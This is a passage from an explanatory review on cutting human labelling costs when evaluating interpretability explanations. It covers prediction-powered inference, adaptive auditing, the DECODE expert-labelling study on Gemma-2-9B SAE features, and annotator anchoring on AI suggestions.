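Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. With yes-or-no scores, the best possible saving was less than half the labels, except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The saving grew somewhat when the judge gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Earlier studies that applied PPI to language models rarely found that it cut the labels needed for the same precision by more than a third.

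Researchers can get around the limit when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when they have enough data to train a specialised judge. Checking could well be easier for some explanations. For example, testing whether a feature is active on Arabic script is easier than noticing the pattern in the first place. Dorner and colleagues also considered dividing the items into groups and sampling from each, but their experiments suggest that this rarely cuts the number of human labels needed by more than half when the evaluated model is at least as good as the judge.

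### Which scorer saves the most labels

Researchers often want to know which of two explainers is better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such comparisons are more fragile than estimates of how good one model is, because a correction that works for one model may not work for the other. For instance, a scorer biased toward long explanations would overrate the wordier explainer. The safe approach is to have people label a sample of explanations from both.

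In August 2026, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted PPI to comparisons of this kind. They worked on machine translation, where people and automatic metrics score the output of competing systems. For each sentence, the method takes the difference between the two systems' human scores and the difference between their metric scores. If there are many sentences without human scores, the share of human labels that the metric saves is approximately

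$$\text{Corr}(Y_1 - Y_2,\; F_1 - F_2)^2$$

where *Y* is a human score and *F* a metric score. Averaging this over all pairs of systems gives the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. A metric with a ratio of 0.4 would need about 40% fewer human labels for the same precision. Resampling experiments confirmed that the ratio tracks the labels actually saved, and on six translation datasets it ranked metrics more consistently than existing measures did.

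Squaring the correlation has an odd consequence. A metric that gives low scores to whatever people like is as useful as one that agrees with them, because the weight λ can be negative. It also means that moderate correlations save very little. The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what the proxies in earlier interpretability studies could save if researchers only wanted an average human score:

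| Proxy | Correlation with people | Labels it could save |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Interpretability Score, for image models | 0.80 | 64% |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 48% |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 36% |
| Detection | 0.59 | 35% |
| Comparing embeddings | 0.32 | 10% |

The last four correlations come from only 81 explanations, so the savings could be quite different on another set. Correlations between differences may also be lower than these, since two explanations of the same feature are often similar.

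### Asking people about the uncertain cases

PPI uses the scorer's answers but still picks the human sample at random, so people spend much of their time confirming easy cases. In November 2026, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, presented a method that sends people more of the uncertain ones. It adjusts its choices as the labels come in:

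1. One or more language models judge the next item.
2. A program uses the labels so far to predict the human answer, *m*, and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. It sends the item to a person with a probability π that is higher when the prediction is more uncertain. Every item has at least a small chance.
4. It updates the estimate and the confidence interval, then moves on to the next item.

Where the predicted chance of a yes is 50%, a person checks about 3.6 times as many items as where it is 98%. To keep this from biasing the result, the program weights the labels as in importance sampling. In its simplest form, an unchecked item contributes *m* to the average, and a checked item with human answer *Y* contributes

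$$m + \frac{Y - m}{\pi}$$

Suppose the program predicts 0.9 for an item and has a 20% chance of asking a person, who would say no (0). The item adds 0.9 to the total if the program doesn't ask and 0.9 − 0.9/0.2 = −3.6 if it does. The average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−3.6) = 0, which is the right answer for this item even though the prediction was badly wrong.

The researchers tested the method on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The method needed about 870 human labels to produce a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide, roughly 21% fewer than the strongest rival method, which needed about 1,100.

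A plain random sample of 384 labels gives an interval that narrow at 95% confidence without a language model. The adaptive method needs more labels because its interval stays valid however often researchers check it, so they can stop as soon as the result is precise enough. If they did the same with an ordinary interval, it could miss the true value more often than the stated 5% of the time. Researchers who can fix their sample size in advance don't need this protection and are better off with an ordinary interval, which takes fewer labels.

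In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied similar ideas to ranking many models at once. Their method reduced costs by up to 53%, but only in experiments with synthetic data. They also proved that, unless the judge is perfect, some comparisons must continue to be chosen at random. Otherwise, nobody can reliably detect the judge's errors on unchecked cases.

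### What a corrected average leaves out

These savings were found in judging chatbots and translations, and they may differ for explanations of units. In interpretability, *Beyond Top Activations* used a related correction, using SigLIP to help choose which images people labelled and then reweighting the answers. Paulo et al. and Zimmermann et al. collected human ratings to check how closely their scores matched people's. Where such ratings come from a random sample of units, researchers could also use them to correct the average score without taking more of people's time.

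A correction can only align the proxy's average with human judgments, including mistaken ones. If people see only the images that activate a neuron most strongly, they might accept "animal" as an explanation for a neuron that responds only to pets. That explanation would then be counted as faithful in the corrected estimate. Halving the number of labels could help if researchers use the time saved to check the remaining ones more carefully.

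The correction also doesn't change individual scores, so it doesn't show which explanations are wrong. In the first row of the invented example, the scorer accepts 8,192 explanations, including about 1,229 unfaithful ones, and wrongly rejects about the same number of faithful ones. A separate random sample of 200 accepted explanations would show that about 85% are faithful, to within 5 percentage points. That may be enough for someone who wants to use many features together and can tolerate some bad explanations. Someone who wants to find all the unfaithful ones would have to read all 8,192, which would take about 109 hours.

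## Three experts check 16,384 explained features

In November 2026, to find out which explanations are wrong, Kim and colleagues tried to label every feature of an SAE while experts looked at fewer than 1% of them. Their system, DECODE, combines active learning, automatic scores and expert judgement. Three interpretability researchers used it on the 16,384 features of one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google.

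### Three questions and five categories

The expert answers one question at a time:

1. **Do two similar features divide a concept sensibly?** If the boundary between them is arbitrary, the expert labels the pair *Incoherent Splitting*.
2. **Do the explanations match the feature's activating examples?** If so, the feature is *Well-Explained*.
3. **If they don't match, what went wrong?** In *Missed Syntax*, the explanations leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix. In *Missed Context*, they leave out a topic or tone. In *Noisy Activation*, the examples have no pattern in common.

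Better prompts for the explainer might fix *Missed Syntax* and *Missed Context*, but the other two failures come from the SAE, which would need retraining. *FADE* (2025), an earlier set of metrics, was also meant to separate bad descriptions from bad features. The paper found that methods relying on a single metric often gave misleading descriptions.

One pair of features shows why the first question needs a comparison. Feature 13143 was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Feature 13256 was active only on "state". Expert P1 noticed that the first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Each explanation was accurate on its own, so someone checking one feature at a time would have passed both.

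### Why features split

Large SAEs often divide one concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. This can be harmless. For example, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". But they also found an example of what they call absorption. A feature that was active on most words starting with "s" was inactive on "short", where a feature for the word "short" was active instead.

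The training penalty on active features causes this. With separate features for "starts with S" and "short", the SAE must activate both to represent the word. If the "short" feature also contributes the "starts with S" pattern, the SAE can reconstruct the word just as well with one active feature.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features appeared independently, an SAE recovered them perfectly. When one feature appeared only alongside another, the SAE's feature for the more general one switched off whenever the more specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not seem enough to prevent it. *C2R* presents a training method intended to reduce both splitting and absorption.

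Experts can't compare all 134 million pairs of features, so by default DECODE shows them only pairs whose patterns of neuron activations have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40. This filter could miss some absorption. The "short" feature had a similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that represents "starts with S", so the filter might well have skipped that pair.

### Agreement among three explainers

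Each feature comes with 20 activating examples, spread evenly from weak to strong, and an explanation from each of three language models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each explanation has a fuzzing score, a detection score and a score from comparing embeddings. Since nobody knows the correct explanations, Kim and colleagues use agreement among the explainers as a proxy for correctness, much as social scientists do when several people code the same interviews.

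A program splits the explanations into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each explainer has a total weight of 1, shared equally among its phrases, so a wordy explanation doesn't count for more. If group *k* contains phrases from *e*ₖ explainers with a total weight of *W*ₖ, the agreement score is

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_k \frac{e_k - 1}{2}\,W_k$$

Suppose Llama and Gemini each write one phrase about missing things, while GPT-4o mini writes one about missing things and one about legal documents. The "missing" group contains phrases from all three explainers and has a weight of 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The legal phrase is alone in its group and adds nothing, so the score is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83.

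Agreement is weaker evidence if the explainers tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models, then *k* models are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

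independent votes. With φ = 0.39, the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Three explainers with the same correlation would be worth 1.7 votes, although explaining features is a different task and the correlation may be different too. Using explainers from three developers, as DECODE does, probably helps. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also have more strongly correlated errors, so better explainers would not necessarily make their agreement more trustworthy.

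### Typical features, then uncertain ones, then disputed ones

DECODE uses the active learning loop described earlier, but changes how it ranks features as labels accumulate. It starts with typical ones. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, define the typicality of an input *x* from its distance to its *K* nearest neighbours:

$$\text{typicality}(x) = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert x - x_i \rVert\right)^{-1}$$

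An input whose average distance from its neighbours is 0.5 scores 2, and one whose average distance is 4 scores 0.25. The program divides the features (or pairs) into 20 or 30 clusters and shows the expert the most typical one from each. The expert therefore sees varied examples before there are enough labels to estimate the classifier's uncertainty.

Hacohen and colleagues explain the order with a simple model. Suppose 80% of inputs are easy and 20% are hard, the error on each kind falls exponentially with the number of labels, and a label on a hard input teaches a tenth as much. The total error after *m*₁ easy and *m*₂ hard labels is

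$$0.8\,e^{-m_1} + 0.2\,e^{-0.1\,m_2}$$

It is better to label more easy inputs than random sampling would until there are about five labels in total, and more hard inputs after that. The exact number matters little, but the same switch appeared in experiments with image classifiers. One classifier reached 93.2% accuracy on the ten categories of CIFAR-10 with only ten labelled images, chosen for being typical, and the rest of the dataset unlabelled.

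In the next phase, DECODE ranks features by how close they are to the classifier's decision boundary. The classifier is a support vector machine, which sets the boundary to make the gap between categories as wide as possible. In the last phase, DECODE trains two other kinds of classifier on the same labels and shows the expert cases where the main classifier is confident but the other two outvote it, which can help catch confident mistakes.

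The expert uses a chart of how many predictions change after each new label to decide when to switch phases. The classifier then labels everything that remains, a step called label propagation. Its inputs are 8 numbers for each pair, or 11 for each feature, such as the automatic scores and the agreement among explainers. They don't include the examples or explanations themselves.

### About two hours per expert

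Each expert had a 30-minute tutorial and then completed all three stages alone:

| Expert | Labels on pairs | Labels on explanations | Labels on causes of failure | Total labels | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 59 | 45 | 34 | 138 | 127 |
| P2 | 79 | 36 | 52 | 167 | 112 |
| P3 | 59 | 48 | 61 | 168 | 132 |

The average was 0.78 minutes per label, rising from 0.6 for pairs to 1.0 for causes of failure, which all three found the hardest. Some features needed more than one label, so the experts gave a final category by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 features. The classifier labelled the other 99%:

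| Category | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent Splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well-Explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed Syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed Context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy Activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

In every session, noisy features made up 43–46% of the total, while the two explainer failures together made up only 5–9%. If these figures are right, better prompts would not solve most of the problem.

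The totals for the smaller categories are much less certain. P2 ended up with 17 times as many *Missed Syntax* features as P1, but P2's total came from six hand labels and P1's from three. P1's 731 *Missed Context* features came from two hand labels.

### How good the labels were

Kim and colleagues tested the labels on 233 features and measured quality with macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the five categories. Here precision *P* is the share of features given a label that deserve it, and recall *R* is the share of those deserving it that got it:

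$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c=1}^{5} F_1^{(c)}$$

A rare category therefore counts as much as a common one. Only 27 of the 233 features belonged to *Missed Syntax* or *Missed Context*. Someone who never used those two labels could be right on 88% of features, but their macro-F1 would be below 0.60.

For comparison, the researchers also labelled every feature by applying fixed rules to the automatic scores, with no human judgement:

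| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert's session | 0.37–0.41 |
| Hand labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| Propagated labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Two hours of an expert's time seems to have added almost nothing to the overall score. But the errors were very different, as the recall for the three larger categories shows:

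| Category | Automatic scores alone | Experts' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent Splitting | 77% | 23–44% |
| Well-Explained | 84% | 55–75% |
| Noisy Activation | 10% | 67–87% |

The automatic rules labelled 58% of the noisy features *Well-Explained*. A researcher who wants to avoid building on meaningless features would do better with any of the experts' sessions, though the automatic rules might be preferable for keeping as many good features as possible. Recall doesn't count features wrongly labelled noisy, so part of the experts' advantage on noisy features could come from using the noisy label more freely.

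### Three reasons for caution

The first problem is the standard used to judge the experts' labels. One author and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, separately labelled the 233 features without seeing the experts' labels. The author then read Claude's reasons and chose the final labels. This took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature, which allowed more care than the experts could take. But Kim and colleagues say that the result reflects the author's reading of the categories and is not an independent truth. An expert could reasonably draw the line between noisy and well-explained features elsewhere, and would score lower for doing so.

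The 233 features are also unusual. They are the ones at least one expert had labelled by hand, and DECODE had picked many of them because they were uncertain or disputed. Propagated labels may therefore be better on the other 16,151 features than 0.23–0.29 suggests, but nobody has measured this.

The combined score of 0.62 is weak evidence of how well propagation works. At least one expert had labeled each of the 233 features by hand, so combining all three experts' labels replaced every propagated label in the test. The score is in line with the 0.60–0.65 that individual experts reached on features they had looked at themselves. Replacing propagated labels with hand labels gave a net gain of 158 correct labels across the three sessions, while majority voting, which applied to only 33 features, gave a net gain of 9.

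One likely reason for the poor propagated labels is that the classifier relies heavily on scores the experts hardly used. P1 ignored the scores as uninformative, P3 said they had little influence, and P2 looked at them but never changed a judgement because of them. If two failures produce similar scores, the classifier can't tell them apart, however carefully the expert labels them.

The main finding is better supported because it doesn't depend on propagation. Among the features labelled by hand, noisy ones outnumbered the two explainer failures combined by 16 to 5, 20 to 9 and 25 to 6. But "noisy" only means that an expert saw no pattern in the activating examples. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that would look noisy here even though it clearly makes a model produce words about reputation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such features, and those that respond to several things,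 may need a category of their own. Labels for individual features are much weaker evidence, particularly when they distinguish *Missed Syntax* from *Missed Context*.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

Before looking at the examples, P2 read the phrases that the explainers agreed on. For feature 10361, the phrase was "missing". P2 looked for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanations. In the third stage, P2 noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. P2 did the same for two other features. P1 and P3 formed their own hypotheses first and made no such reversals.

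Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but larger experiments show the same tendency. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label quotes from community conversations. The majority labels included 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when people worked without seeing them, and 81–87% when people saw them. Seeing the suggestions made people more confident but no faster. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers were the same. Explanations could look more faithful in the same way if people judge them after reading them.

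Expertise reduces anchoring but doesn't remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement. The AI estimate influenced them nearly as much as their own first estimate did. Its influence was stronger under time pressure and weaker among people with more experience.

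The kind of error also affects how often people catch it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. They caught 82% of the mistyped numbers but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules. They also flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct figure. DECODE may create a similar incentive to accept explanations, since rejecting one sends the feature on to a harder question.

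A simple remedy is to show the evidence first. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries influenced people's ratings more when they appeared before user reviews rather than after them, while the reviews had the same influence either way. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's answer only after giving their own. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) instead shows reviewers two conflicting answers, so there is no single suggestion to accept. Kim and colleagues recommend putting the evidence first, but their first stage displays the best-scoring explanation above each feature's examples.

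### Which cases people should judge

DECODE sends people uncertain cases and leaves confident ones to the classifier. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar division at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences that needed fact-checking. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the majority of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Giving people only those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

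Accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw the AI's web searches and the quotations it had found, without its conclusions. When people saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they did worse on the sentences the AI had got wrong. As the raters gained practice, even the quotations stopped helping, and seeing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy. DECODE's outlines around repeated words are like the quotations, while the phrases shared by several explainers are closer to a verdict.

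This division works only if the machine is usually right when it is confident, which Jain and colleagues checked, and if people can agree on the answer. Agreement between pairs of DECODE's experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, similar to the 0.49 between two people in Lasy and colleagues' test. DECODE's experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones, and each expert's classifier then applied that expert's standard to thousands of features. Kim and colleagues suggest sending borderline features to several experts and recording the decisions in a shared codebook.

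*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) follows a similar plan. One psychologist checks labels proposed by a language model, and three decide the uncertain cases together. In a trial on 723 candidate features, the model kept 286 and the psychologists kept 138, of which the model had also kept 103. Reading only the model's selection would have cut the psychologists' work by 60% but missed a quarter of the features they considered valid.

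### Checking a random sample

As another safeguard, P1 suggested showing experts a random sample of the features that the classifier labelled with confidence. DECODE's last phase shows them only the features on which the three classifiers disagree. All three learn from the same hand labels and the same few numbers, so they can easily agree on a wrong label.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes such a failure in a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. Many labels were wrong in the same way, and a model trained on them became confident in the wrong answers. Automatic error detection therefore could not establish the error rate, and people had to review documents. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of checked items to decide which cases a machine may label. This method limits the error rate with high probability, and it cut annotation costs by 78.51% in tests.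 But it needs correct answers for the sample, and DECODE's experts often disagreed about which answers were correct.

At 0.8 minutes each, checking 200 random features would take 2 hours and 40 minutes and would estimate the share of correct labels to within 7 percentage points. But the sample would include only about one of P1's 70 *Missed Syntax* features. Checking 50 features from each category would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and would estimate each category's share to within 14 points. The reviewer should not see the propagated label, and should preferably be someone other than the expert who trained the classifier. The results could then be used to correct the category totals, as with any other proxy.

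The sample also has to include features that the machine rejected. In *Less is Enough* (2026), two annotators checked 100 random features for each task, but all of them came from the features GPT-4o mini had selected as relevant, so the annotators could not find relevant features that it had missed.

A random sample may be enough, without a classifier, if the only goal is to find the main source of failure. An expert could label 150 random features in two hours, about as long as a DECODE session, and estimate the share of noisy ones to within 8 percentage points. The study didn't make this comparison, so its results don't show how much the seeding order helped. A random sample would be a poor way to find split concepts, though, because the chance that 150 random features would include both "sta" and "state" is about 1 in 12,000.
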